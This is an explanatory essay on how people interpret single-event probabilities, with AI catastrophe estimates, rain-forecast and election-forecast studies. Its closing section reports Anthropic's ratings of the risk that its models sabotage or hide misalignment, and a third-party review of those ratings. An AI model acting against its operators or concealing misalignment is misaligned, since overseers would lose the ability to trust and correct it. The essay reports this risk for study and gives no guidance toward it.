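# How the public reads single-event probabilities, and how to state and defend AI risk estimates

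## What a probability of one event means, and what the AI estimates say

A single-event probability is a percentage that someone puts on one event that will either happen or not, such as a candidate winning an election, a dam failing, or an AI system causing a global catastrophe. Weather services and election forecasters have published such numbers for years. More recently, scientists and company heads have regularly used them in public arguments about AI, putting the chance of disaster at 10%, 25%, or even 99%.

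Some of these probabilities are much easier to check than others. If a weather service gives a 30% chance of rain for Tuesday, neither a wet day nor a dry one shows that the forecast was wrong. But the service makes the same forecast on many other days, so anyone with the records can count how often it rained on them. If it rained on about 300 of a thousand such days, the forecasts were sound in that respect. If it rained on 600, they were too low. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe can't be checked this way, because there is only one future to observe and no set of similar cases to count.

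### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about whether a percentage for a single case means anything. On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of times an outcome occurs in a long series. A coin has a probability of one half of landing heads because the share of heads settles near one half over many tosses. The mathematician Richard von Mises gave this reading its strictest form in *Probability, Statistics and Truth* (1928). He applied probability only to what he called a collective, a long series of similar events in which the share of some outcome approaches a fixed limit. The series must also be random, meaning that the limit stays the same in any sub-series picked out without knowing the outcomes. On his view, the word "probability" has no meaning without such a series.

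Von Mises used life insurance as his example. An insurer can find that about 1.1% of its 40-year-old male customers die within the year. Von Mises denied that this gives any one of those men a 1.1% chance of dying that year. The same man also belongs to other groups, such as all insured 40-year-olds or all the men in his town, each with a different death rate, and nothing about him determines which rate is right.

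A percentage is supposed to be a share of a set of similar cases, called the reference class. For AI catastrophe, the choice of class largely determines the estimate. Classing advanced AI with new technologies that alarmed people gives a number near zero, while classing it with arrivals of a more capable species gives a much higher one. Neither class is obviously wrong, but neither is much like advanced AI.

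The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in a 1926 essay called "Truth and Probability", and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, working independently a few years later, instead treated a probability as a degree of belief and tied it to betting. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. If you would be as willing to buy the ticket for 10 cents as to sell it for that price, your probability for the event is 10%. This method doesn't require repeated trials, so it works as well for a one-off event as for a coin toss.

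Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can accept bets that seem fair to them and still be certain to lose money. Suppose a person gives 10% to an event happening and 80% to its not happening. They should be willing to sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens for 10 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't for 80 cents. They collect 90 cents for the pair but have to pay out $1 on one of the tickets, so they lose 10 cents whatever happens. To avoid this sure loss, their two probabilities have to add up to 100%.

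That constraint is fairly weak. It rules out giving an event a 10% chance of happening and an 80% chance of not happening, but it allows both 10% with 90% and 1% with 99%. Two people can look at the same evidence, give estimates that differ by a factor of ten, and both be consistent. When the event is human extinction, the bet also has to stay imaginary. Nobody would be around to collect the winnings, so we can't infer a person's probability from the price they would really pay for the ticket.

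Every figure for AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, because there is no series of similar cases in which to count how often catastrophe happens. Someone who says "there is a 10% chance" is reporting how confident they are, given what they know and assume. That confidence may be well or badly informed, but a listener who hears the figure as a measured rate, like the insurer's 1.1%, has misunderstood what kind of number it is.

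### How to score a forecaster

A forecast resolves when everyone can see whether the event happened. With enough resolved forecasts from one person, we can measure that person's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

A forecast can be well calibrated and still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both calibration and telling wet days from dry ones. In its common form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is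 perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance. If the event doesn't happen, the score is (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01, which is excellent. If it happens, the score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, which is very poor. The forecaster's reasoning is the same in both cases. Even a forecaster who knew that each event truly had a 10% chance would get the very poor score one time in ten.

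Comparing two people on one event isn't much better. If a rival says 1% and nothing happens, the rival scores 0.0001 and wins by about a hundredth of a point. This is very thin evidence, because the rival gave that outcome a 99% chance and the other person gave it 90%, a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. If the event does happen, the ratio is 10 to 1 the other way, which is stronger evidence but still far from proof. Separating the two on their average scores takes many events. If the events are independent and each really has a 10% chance, roughly 180 have to resolve before the expected gap between the two averages is twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for ruling out luck.

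For AI catastrophe the run has a length of one at most.

### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the most carefully specified current figures. They come from Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of forecasters who periodically answer new questions. Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel includes AI experts and members of the public, as well as superforecasters, who are picked for their unusually accurate records on short-run forecasting questions.

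The question was about a global catastrophe directly caused by AI, meaning one that kills, within five years, more than a tenth of everyone who was living when those five years began. With today's population that means over 800 million deaths. Panellists gave conditional forecasts, probabilities that hold only if some stated condition is met. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers and no more. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

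| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030, although both 2030 numbers are tiny. Each row gives the experts' probability if that scenario happens, so a reader who wants an unconditional probability has to decide how likely each scenario is. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would get about 6% by 2100.

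In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how much harm would occur before anyone intervened, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules long before a tenth of humanity had died. The panel's answers on a much milder event are consistent with this. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%.

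The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the risk of a catastrophe of the larger size from any cause. Given rapid AI progress, the median expert estimated a 15% chance by 2100, compared with 10% for one caused by AI. The researchers also calculated AI's share of each expert's total risk estimate. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

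Another large group of experts, surveyed at about the same time, gave estimates that look very different. Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study with 272 participants. In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the participants judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk to have a more than 10% chance of turning catastrophic. A chart of the results in Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*, shows a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities alone between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual.

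One set of experts gave 21.5% by 2030, and the median expert in the other gave at most 1%. Most of that gap could come from different definitions of "catastrophe". In the Delphi study, as IDM describes it, more than a million deaths qualified, and so did losses above $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The other panel had in mind a death toll some 800 times higher. The two groups may also disagree about AI, but readers can't tell from these figures.

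### What individuals have said

Individual scientists and executives usually get a looser question about their p(doom), which is their own probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Scribner notes that some people who give a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. In July 2025, he estimated a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, according to the session summary in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In August 2026, he gave CNN a range of 10% to 20% and said that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess from gut feeling. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that range as his estimate of the chance of human extinction.

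On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Hinton responded on the BBC's *Newsnight* the next day. According to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, he said that 10% seemed reasonable enough and 1% would be silly, but that nobody knows how to produce a good estimate. He also said he used to put the danger 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten years or less.

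Hinton's view is far gloomier than the expert panel's. He gives a 10% chance that everyone dies, possibly within a decade. The panel's median expert, even assuming rapid progress, gave a 5% chance by 2050 of an event that could kill as few as one person in ten.

At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for his p(doom), which Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defines as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said that he hated the term, and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That description also fits many futures in which plenty of people are still alive. His number is higher than Hinton's, but it doesn't show that he thinks extinction is more likely than Hinton does.

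Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the company AMI Labs, are at opposite ends of the range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists Yampolskiy at 99.9% and LeCun at below 0.01%, while Scribner lists Yampolskiy at 99.99%. The chance of avoiding doom is one in a thousand under Yampolskiy's first figure and one in ten thousand under the second, a tenfold difference. Scribner reports no figure for LeCun, who calls any estimate a wild guess and says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

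Grey and Segerie list estimates from ten other people, ranging from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to above 95% for the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They also cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the probability of extinction within 100 years at 14.4% on average, with individual answers from about zero to near certainty. They warn that many of the people on such lists never give a time frame, and that some mean extinction while others mean a permanent loss of human power. Different definitions can't fully explain a gap between 0% and 95%, so some of the spread must be disagreement about AI, but readers can't tell from the list how much.

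### The 2022 tournament

People still cite older estimates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in these arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the expert panel, held the tournament from June to October 2022. Specialists and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population of 5,000 or fewer, according to the blog post *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023).

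These medians cover every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, though people sometimes quote them as though they were about AI. For extinction caused by AI alone, Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* gives medians of 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. The two groups differed more on AI, in percentage points, than on any other subject. Few participants changed their minds, even after months of argument and with money offered for persuading others.

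The tournament closed just before the release of ChatGPT, so its AI figures reflect what people thought then. The experts' 20% for any catastrophe is higher than the 15% from 2026, but the difference doesn't show a decline, because the later figure assumes rapid AI progress and comes from a different group of experts.

### Who would keep the score

Many forecasts, including those of presidential elections, concern events that happen at most once. An election has a date, an agreed winner and many people alive afterward to assess the forecast, but the event a p(doom) describes often has none of these.

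A forecast of doom without a date can never resolve as a no. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is compatible with any number of uneventful decades, because doom could still come later. Adding a date fixes this, but people can score the forecast only if humanity survives. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If humanity is still here in 2037, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0001, and the 1% forecast does better because lower scores are better. Any record of extinction forecasts that people can read will therefore favour whoever gave the lowest figure, even if the true chance was 50%.

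The expert panel's definition avoids part of this problem, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would leave survivors who could score the forecasts. But for forecasts that run to 2100, hardly any of the forecasters will be alive to learn the result.

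## Stating what the percentage refers to

If forecasters don't say what their percentage is a percentage of, readers decide for themselves, often wrongly. The best evidence comes from weather forecasts. American news media have given chances of rain since 1965, yet many people still misread them.

### What people hear in a 30% chance of rain

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, surveyed 750 people in public places in five cities in the autumn of 2002. They asked what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means and offered three answers: it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third, that when the weather is like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten. Someone who chooses the region or the time thinks it will certainly rain and is unsure only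 where or for how long.

| City | People surveyed | Chances of rain in the mass media | Chose "days" | Most popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | About two-thirds | Days |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | A fifth to a third | Time |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | A fifth to a third | Time |
| Milan | 203 | Only on the internet | A fifth to a third | Time |
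| Athens | 108 | None | A fifth to a third | Time |

About a quarter of the New Yorkers chose "time" and a few chose "region." In all four European cities, people most often picked "days" as the worst of the three answers. "A percentage of days is most absurd," one person in Milan said. Explaining the forecast in their own words, several people in New York and Berlin said it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

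People learned little from exposure to such forecasts. Those who had lived with them for a larger part of their lives were more likely to choose "days", but the correlation was only 0.2. Some official explanations made things worse. The Dutch weather institute told readers on its website that a higher percentage meant the meteorologist was more certain, but then matched the percentages to how much of the country would get wet.

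Psychologist Susan Joslyn and two colleagues found the same errors among more than 450 college students in the Pacific Northwest, according to the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009). In their first experiment, students read a forecast and answered how much of the time it would rain and over how much of the region. The forecast gave neither, and only 43% of the students said so for both questions. In a later experiment, some students read the chance of no rain as well as the chance of rain. This made errors significantly less likely, but nearly half of all the students in that experiment, including those who read only the chance of rain, got it wrong.

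More recent German results are no better. In *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig asked a nationally representative sample of 1,004 people the question in January 2017. Only 23% chose the answer that the percentage refers to days, while 47% chose the area. Of 144 experts at the German weather service, 77% chose days and 21% chose the area. Vankita Brown, a social scientist at the US National Weather Service who studies how the public reads forecasts, told a reporter that she wasn't sure how to interpret a 20% chance of rain (Connecticut Public, 2014).

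Some of these low scores may come from the way researchers worded the question. In *Not as gloomy as we thought*, 92 Americans rated five explanations of a rain forecast and found "30% of the days like tomorrow" the hardest to understand. The researchers replaced it with "30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". An ensemble is the set of computer simulations that a weather service uses to work out the chance of rain. Of the people who then chose one of the listed answers, 67% chose the "ensemble" answer, compared with 53% who chose the "days" answer in an earlier study. On a separate question, 73% knew that it might not rain at all.

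The improvement is real but probably smaller than it looks. In a pilot study, 29% of people took the new wording to mean a share of forecasters, which is also a mistake, and the main study didn't list that interpretation as a separate answer. Scores were also fairly high in a YouGov poll of 1,000 US adults in April 2023, where 63% correctly interpreted "Precipitation: 80%". But the correct answer simply repeated that there was an 80% probability of rain, so people could choose it without knowing what the 80% was a share of.

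### Whether the misreading matters

People may not need the textbook definition to use a forecast well. Abraham, Bartlett and colleagues (2015), in *Do location-specific forecasts pose a new challenge for communicating uncertainty?*, surveyed 274 people in and around Reading, England. Only 27% chose the "days" answer, but respondents generally seemed to make appropriate decisions when asked whether they would change their plans for an outdoor event or when they would schedule an activity. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), a review, concludes that people can understand and use probabilities without advanced training in statistics, and that they make better decisions with probabilities than with forecasts of a single outcome.

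The five-city survey also gives this objection some support. On average, people who chose "days" would take an umbrella on an hour's errand once the chance of rain reached 56%, compared with 54% for those who chose "time" and 51% for those who chose "region". These differences are small, given that the groups disagree about whether it will rain at all.

However, the students in Joslyn's study who misread the forecast were more likely to say they would carry an umbrella or wear a hooded jacket, as if rain were certain. Fleischhut and her colleagues worry more about trust. If someone takes 30% to mean rain over 30% of the area, a completely dry day looks like a false alarm, even though the forecast allowed for it.

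For everyday choices about rain, I think the objection mostly holds.

People have thousands of chances to learn how to act on a 30% chance of rain. Anyone who gets wet too often can start carrying an umbrella at a lower percentage, even if they can't say what the percentage refers to. Readers of an AI risk estimate get no such practice, so they can rely only on its wording.

### Why AI has no "days like tomorrow"

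In *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?*, Gigerenzer and Galesic ask, "Thirty per cent of what?" When patients aren't told, they supply their own answer. The five-city paper describes a psychiatrist who used to tell patients starting on Prozac that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. He switched to saying that three to five of every ten patients have such a problem, which seemed to put people more at ease.

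Gigerenzer and his colleagues recommend stating what the percentage refers to in rain forecasts too. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain should say that some rain follows in three out of ten cases when meteorologists make this prediction, and that the percentage doesn't refer to how long, where or how much it will rain. But in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, Juanchich and Sirota (2016) tested 1,337 people in Britain and the United States and found that naming the reference class helped only when the forecast also made the target area explicit.

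Even a careful forecaster has to decide which class to name. According to *What are we weighting for?* (2020), a 70% chance of rain can mean that it rains in 70% of a weather service's simulations of tomorrow, or that it rained on 70% of the past days that followed similar conditions. The two methods can give different percentages for the same day. This is the reference class problem, which von Mises raised with his insured 40-year-old. For rain, a weather service can solve it in practice by trying both methods for a few hundred days and keeping the one that scores better.

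Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe. Suppose someone classes AI with earlier technologies, none of which has killed a tenth of humanity. After *n* cases without a disaster, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of one in the next case at 1 in *n* + 2. With 20 earlier technologies, that gives 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. With 200, it gives 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. The estimate falls ninefold if the person counts radio, television and radar as separate technologies and divides everything else as finely, and no further observation will show which count was right.

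So an AI forecaster has no honest equivalent of "in three out of ten cases". The closest match among the pedestrians' answers came from a young woman in Athens, who said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of them tomorrow. *On Individual Risk* (2014) tentatively labels this "a metaphysical interpretation". A 10% estimate for AI can be phrased the same way, as 10 of 100 futures, but those futures exist only in the forecaster's imagination.

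In 1980, Allan Murphy and colleagues asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, about a 30% rain forecast. As Gigerenzer and colleagues recount, 56% thought it gave the chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area, and 39% correctly chose the chance at any one point. Murphy's group concluded that people understood the probability but not the event. This older diagnosis is more useful to AI forecasters because they can define the event, even though they can't supply a reference class.

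### What "doom" covers

People use "doom" for at least three different outcomes: human extinction, a permanent loss of human control over society, or the death of a tenth of humanity (as in the expert panel's question).

These outcomes overlap only partly. If everyone dies within five years, a tenth of humanity has died too, so nobody should give extinction within five years a higher probability than the death of a tenth of humanity in that time. But a slow extinction through falling births might never involve a tenth of humanity dying within five years. Humans could also lose control for good without anyone dying. And a terrorist group could use AI to design a virus that kills a billion people while humans remain in control of every AI system.

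One person could therefore have several values of p(doom). They might give extinction by 2100 a 2% chance, the death of at least a tenth of humanity 6%, and permanent loss of control 15%. The published figure could vary more than sevenfold depending on which outcome an interviewer had in mind, even if the person's beliefs stayed the same.

The choice of event also affects what the percentage means for an individual, much as the chance of rain somewhere in the area differs from the chance of rain at your house. A 10% chance of extinction means each person has a 10% chance of dying in it, while a 10% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity at random means each person has a 1% chance of dying in it.

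A listener may mistake a 10% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity for a prediction that AI will kill 10% of people, which is the "region" mistake again. "Experts put the risk at 10%" could sound as if one expert in ten expects a disaster, as some pedestrians thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. The rain studies didn't test AI estimates, so we can only guess how often people misread them in these ways.

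A missing time frame causes a different confusion. Someone can say without contradiction that the risk from today's models is low and that the risk over the next decade is about 10%. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% this year and doubles every year, provided that none has happened yet. The total over ten years is 9.9%, and about half of it falls in the final year. Even a constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 9.6% over a decade.

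### Four things to state

Readers can't tell what an estimate means unless it specifies the event, the deadline, the condition and whose probability it is. For example, "There's a 10% chance that AI ends in catastrophe" names an event, though vaguely, and omits the other three.

| Part | In the original claim | In a version that could resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Catastrophe", undefined | AI systems acting against their operators' instructions kill at least 10 million people within 12 months, in the majority view of a panel of judges chosen in advance |
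| Deadline | None | The deaths occur between 1 January 2033 and 31 December 2040 |
| Condition | None | By the end of 2032, the same judges agree that AI can do nearly any computer-based job as well as a skilled worker |
| Whose probability | Nobody's | One named researcher's, as of December 2026 |

The full question is, "If AI can do nearly any computer-based job as well as a skilled worker by the end of 2032, how likely does this researcher think it is that, from 2033 through 2040, AI systems acting against their operators' instructions will kill at least 10 million people within 12 months?"

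The researcher can't carry the original 10% over to the new question and has to make a new estimate. It may well be much lower, because the new question leaves out terrorists who use AI, deaths after 2040 and any loss of control without mass killing. These omissions are needed to make the question resolvable. Someone who worries mainly about one of the omitted outcomes should write a separate question for it, although permanent loss of control will be hard to judge by any deadline. In 2040, people might agree that AI systems run most governments and still disagree about whether humans could take power back.

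The forecast should also say what happens if the condition isn't met. If AI can't do those jobs by the end of 2032, the forecast lapses, and the absence of a catastrophe shouldn't count for or against it. Conditions about government policy need the same rule.

The publisher should name the person who gave the number, because it is that person's degree of belief. If the number comes from a group, the publisher should say who was in the group and whether the number is a median or an average, since a median of 10% can come from people who nearly all say 10% or from people whose answers range from zero to 90%.

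If the researcher answers 4%, Joslyn's result with the chance of no rain suggests publishing both a 4% chance that this happens by the deadline and a 96% chance that it doesn't.

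## Choosing between percentages, words, ranges and charts

A researcher who thinks an event has a 4% chance of happening can publish the percentage, call the event "unlikely", give a range such as 1% to 10%, or print a grid of 100 squares with four coloured in. All of these can express the same belief, but people read them differently. The most detailed experiments are about elections, where forecasters can describe the same race by a candidate's chance of winning or by the candidate's expected share of the vote.

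### How a narrow lead becomes a high chance

Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote in a two-way race, and the error in such forecasts has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The candidate loses only if the forecast is more than 2 points too high. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens about 16% of the time, so the candidate has an 84% chance of winning. A newspaper that printed the same forecast as 52%, with a margin of error of 4 points, would probably call the race a tie.

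The general rule is:

chance of winning = Φ((expected share − share needed) / standard deviation)

Here Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (2020), Gelman, Hullman and colleagues applied the rule to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign against Donald Trump. They assumed that Biden needed 51.7% of the votes cast for the two men, because the electoral college favoured Trump.

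| Biden's expected share | Standard deviation | Biden's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 2 points | 87.5% |
| 53.5% | 2 points | 81.6% |
| 54% | 3 points | About 78% |

A shift of half a percentage point in the national vote changes Biden's chance of winning by 6 percentage points, and nobody can forecast the vote that precisely. Gelman and colleagues therefore think the last digit of a win probability is uninformative. They think expected vote shares show a forecast's uncertainty better.

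### What people make of each form

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, in *Projecting Confidence* (2020), tested both forms on 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel. Everyone read about an invented Senate race in which one candidate shared most of their views. At random, 1,631 people saw that candidate's expected share of the vote, between 45% and 55%. Another 875 saw the candidate's chance of winning, between 13% and 87%, and 1,645 saw both. These are the average answers for the strongest forecasts:

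| What people read | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| An expected share of 55% | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| An 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who read the win probability expected a landslide, but they put the chance of winning 17 points below the stated figure. Across all the forecasts, they also felt 7 points more certain (on a 100-point scale) about who would win than people who read vote shares did. Adding a margin of error to the vote share made no difference to any of the answers.

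Some people confused a candidate's chance of winning with their share of the vote. Of those who saw only a win probability, 8.6% gave that number, or one within a point of it, as the candidate's vote share. Only 0.6% of those who saw just the vote share gave a matching answer, so coincidence explains little of this. If readers of AI estimates make the same mistake as often, about one in twelve would take a 10% chance of catastrophe to mean that 10% of people will die.

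*High Chances and Close Margins* (Urminsky, Shen and Nero, 2018) found a similar pattern with real forecasts. Between August and November 2016, the researchers showed 1,244 people either Hillary Clinton's chance of winning or her expected vote share, both from the website FiveThirtyEight, and asked them to guess the site's other number. People who saw a chance of about 75% overestimated how lopsided the forecast was, guessing a vote share of 61% when the site gave 53%. People who saw a vote share of 53% thought the race was closer than forecast, guessing a 59% chance of winning when the site gave 74%.

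The form also affected how people bet. In another of their experiments, 418 people could bet up to $5 on a basketball game. When one team was a strong favourite, some people read that it had a 91% chance of winning and others read that it should win by 14 points. Those given the percentage bet $2.39 more on the favourite than on the other team, while those given the points margin bet $1.62 more. In a nearly even game, the form made no clear difference.

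In real elections and games, it can be unclear whether the two forecasts match, so Urminsky and colleagues also tested a case with exact answers. A jar holds 99 red and green marbles, and every possible number of red ones is equally likely. A statistician draws 20 marbles, putting each one back, and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the chance that most of the marbles in the jar are red and the expected lead of red over green. If 14 of the 20 are red, the chance is 96% and the expected lead is 36 marbles. The 197 participants, who earned more for accurate guesses, made the same two errors with all four samples tested.

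### Whether win probabilities keep voters at home

If a win probability makes a race look decided, some people may not bother to vote. Westwood and colleagues tested this in a five-round game with 1,171 players. Each player started with $15 and joined a team. A vote cost $1 and, according to the instructions, raised the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw their team's expected vote share and chance of winning, which the researchers had set at random.

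Players voted less when the win probability was further from 50%. Compared with even odds, a 20-point advantage lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points and a 40-point advantage lowered it by 6.9. Vote shares had no detectable effect. But the estimated drop in voting per point was similar, at 0.17 percentage points for win probability and 0.13 for vote share. The vote-share estimate is very noisy, but win probabilities may matter more mainly because they move much further from 50% than vote shares do in the same race.

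The players don't seem to have calculated whether a vote was worth its price. Winning instead of losing was worth $4, so a player who cared only about money should have paid the $1 only if the chance of casting the deciding vote was above 25%. In a follow-up, players told their group had about 500 members responded to the forecasts much like those told it had about 30, even though a deciding vote is less likely in a larger group. They probably relied on a rough sense of whether either side could still win.

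Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight, objected that the evidence contradicted the paper's claims, because people who read win probabilities were underconfident. He's right about the survey, in which people who read 87% answered 70%. Messing replied in *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"* that the paper was about confusion rather than accuracy. He conceded that win probabilities give a slightly more accurate sense of who will win. Someone can underestimate a candidate's chance and still expect a landslide, and that expectation may keep them from voting. But the researchers didn't test this explanation, as Silver pointed out.

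The hosts of FiveThirtyEight's podcast also questioned whether an expected share of 55%, give or take 2 points, is equivalent to an 87% chance of winning, and it isn't. Messing's published calculation uses a standard deviation of 4.5 points for the 87% but a standard error of 1 point for the margin. If the true margin were 2 points, the candidate's chance would be above 99.9%, and a chance of 87% would need a margin of about 9 points. So people who saw the margin felt less certain even though their forecast was stronger. This supports the finding that people underrate a lead in votes, but we can't tell from the survey how large the effect would be if the two forecasts matched, a problem the marble experiment avoids.

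Andrew Gelman accepts that win probabilities lead people to overestimate the margin. He is more doubtful that they affect turnout, because he distrusts claims that small changes in presentation have large effects on behaviour, and he says he doesn't know whether this change could swing an election. Urminsky pooled four studies with 854 people and found no significant effect on whether they intended to vote. Messing and his co-authors answer that stating an intention takes no effort. In their own survey, about 93% of people said they would vote whichever forecast they saw, which made any effect hard to detect.

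For evidence outside the laboratory, Westwood and colleagues cite American election surveys from 1952 to 2016. People who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote than those who expected a close race. This is only a correlation, and most of those elections came before win probabilities were common in the news. It is well established that win probabilities affect people's beliefs about a race, but still only plausible that they affect real turnout.

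### How far words stretch

A word like "unlikely" can't be mistaken for a share of the vote, but people disagree widely about how large a chance it means. In 1951, CIA analyst Sherman Kent's office wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to his 1964 essay "Words of Estimative Probability".

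The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, tried to solve this problem by defining its terms. "Unlikely" means a chance of at most 33%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. David Budescu and colleagues tested the terms in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). People read sentences from the panel's reports and said what probability they thought the panel meant. Their answers were closer to 50% than the definitions, so readers thought an event described as very unlikely was more probable than the panel intended. When the researchers printed the range of percentages beside each term, readers came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished the terms better.

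Adding a single percentage in brackets after a word can help too. In *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About ‘Unlikely (20% Chance)’ Outcomes?*, people saw a spread of possible outcomes and chose the ones that a phrase described. For "unlikely", they tended to choose values near, at or above the maximum, as if the word meant something that hardly ever happens. "Unlikely (20% chance)" didn't remove this tendency, but it led to more accurate answers than the number alone.

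Words can also push people towards a decision. "There is a small chance" draws attention to the event, while "it is unlikely" draws attention to the possibility that it won't happen. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found in 1999 that people were more willing to recommend a treatment if there was "some possibility" that it would help than if its success was "quite uncertain", although they took both phrases to mean about the same probability. An AI company and its critics could therefore agree that a risk is 4% but give the public opposite impressions by describing it in different words.

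### Anthropic's "low" risk

Anthropic uses words to rate the risk that its models contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic rated it "very low but not negligible". In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Someone who hears only that the risk went from "very low" to "low" can't tell whether it rose by half or by a factor of twenty.

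Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its overall rating from many smaller ones. For example, it claims that the models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four arguments support this claim. Two conclude that such a flaw is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several weaker arguments can together support a strong conclusion if they are independent, but readers can't check how they were combined when the individual and overall likelihoods are all given in words.

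Words are even harder to multiply. According to the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic treats the risk from each kind of misalignment as a product of three factors. For misalignment the company has already seen, one factor is "high" and the other two are "low". If "high" means nearly 100% and each "low" means 10%, the product is about 1%. If each "low" means 1%, the product is about 0.01%, a hundred times smaller.

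In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the rating on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's case "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to veto their review, but it made no redactions.

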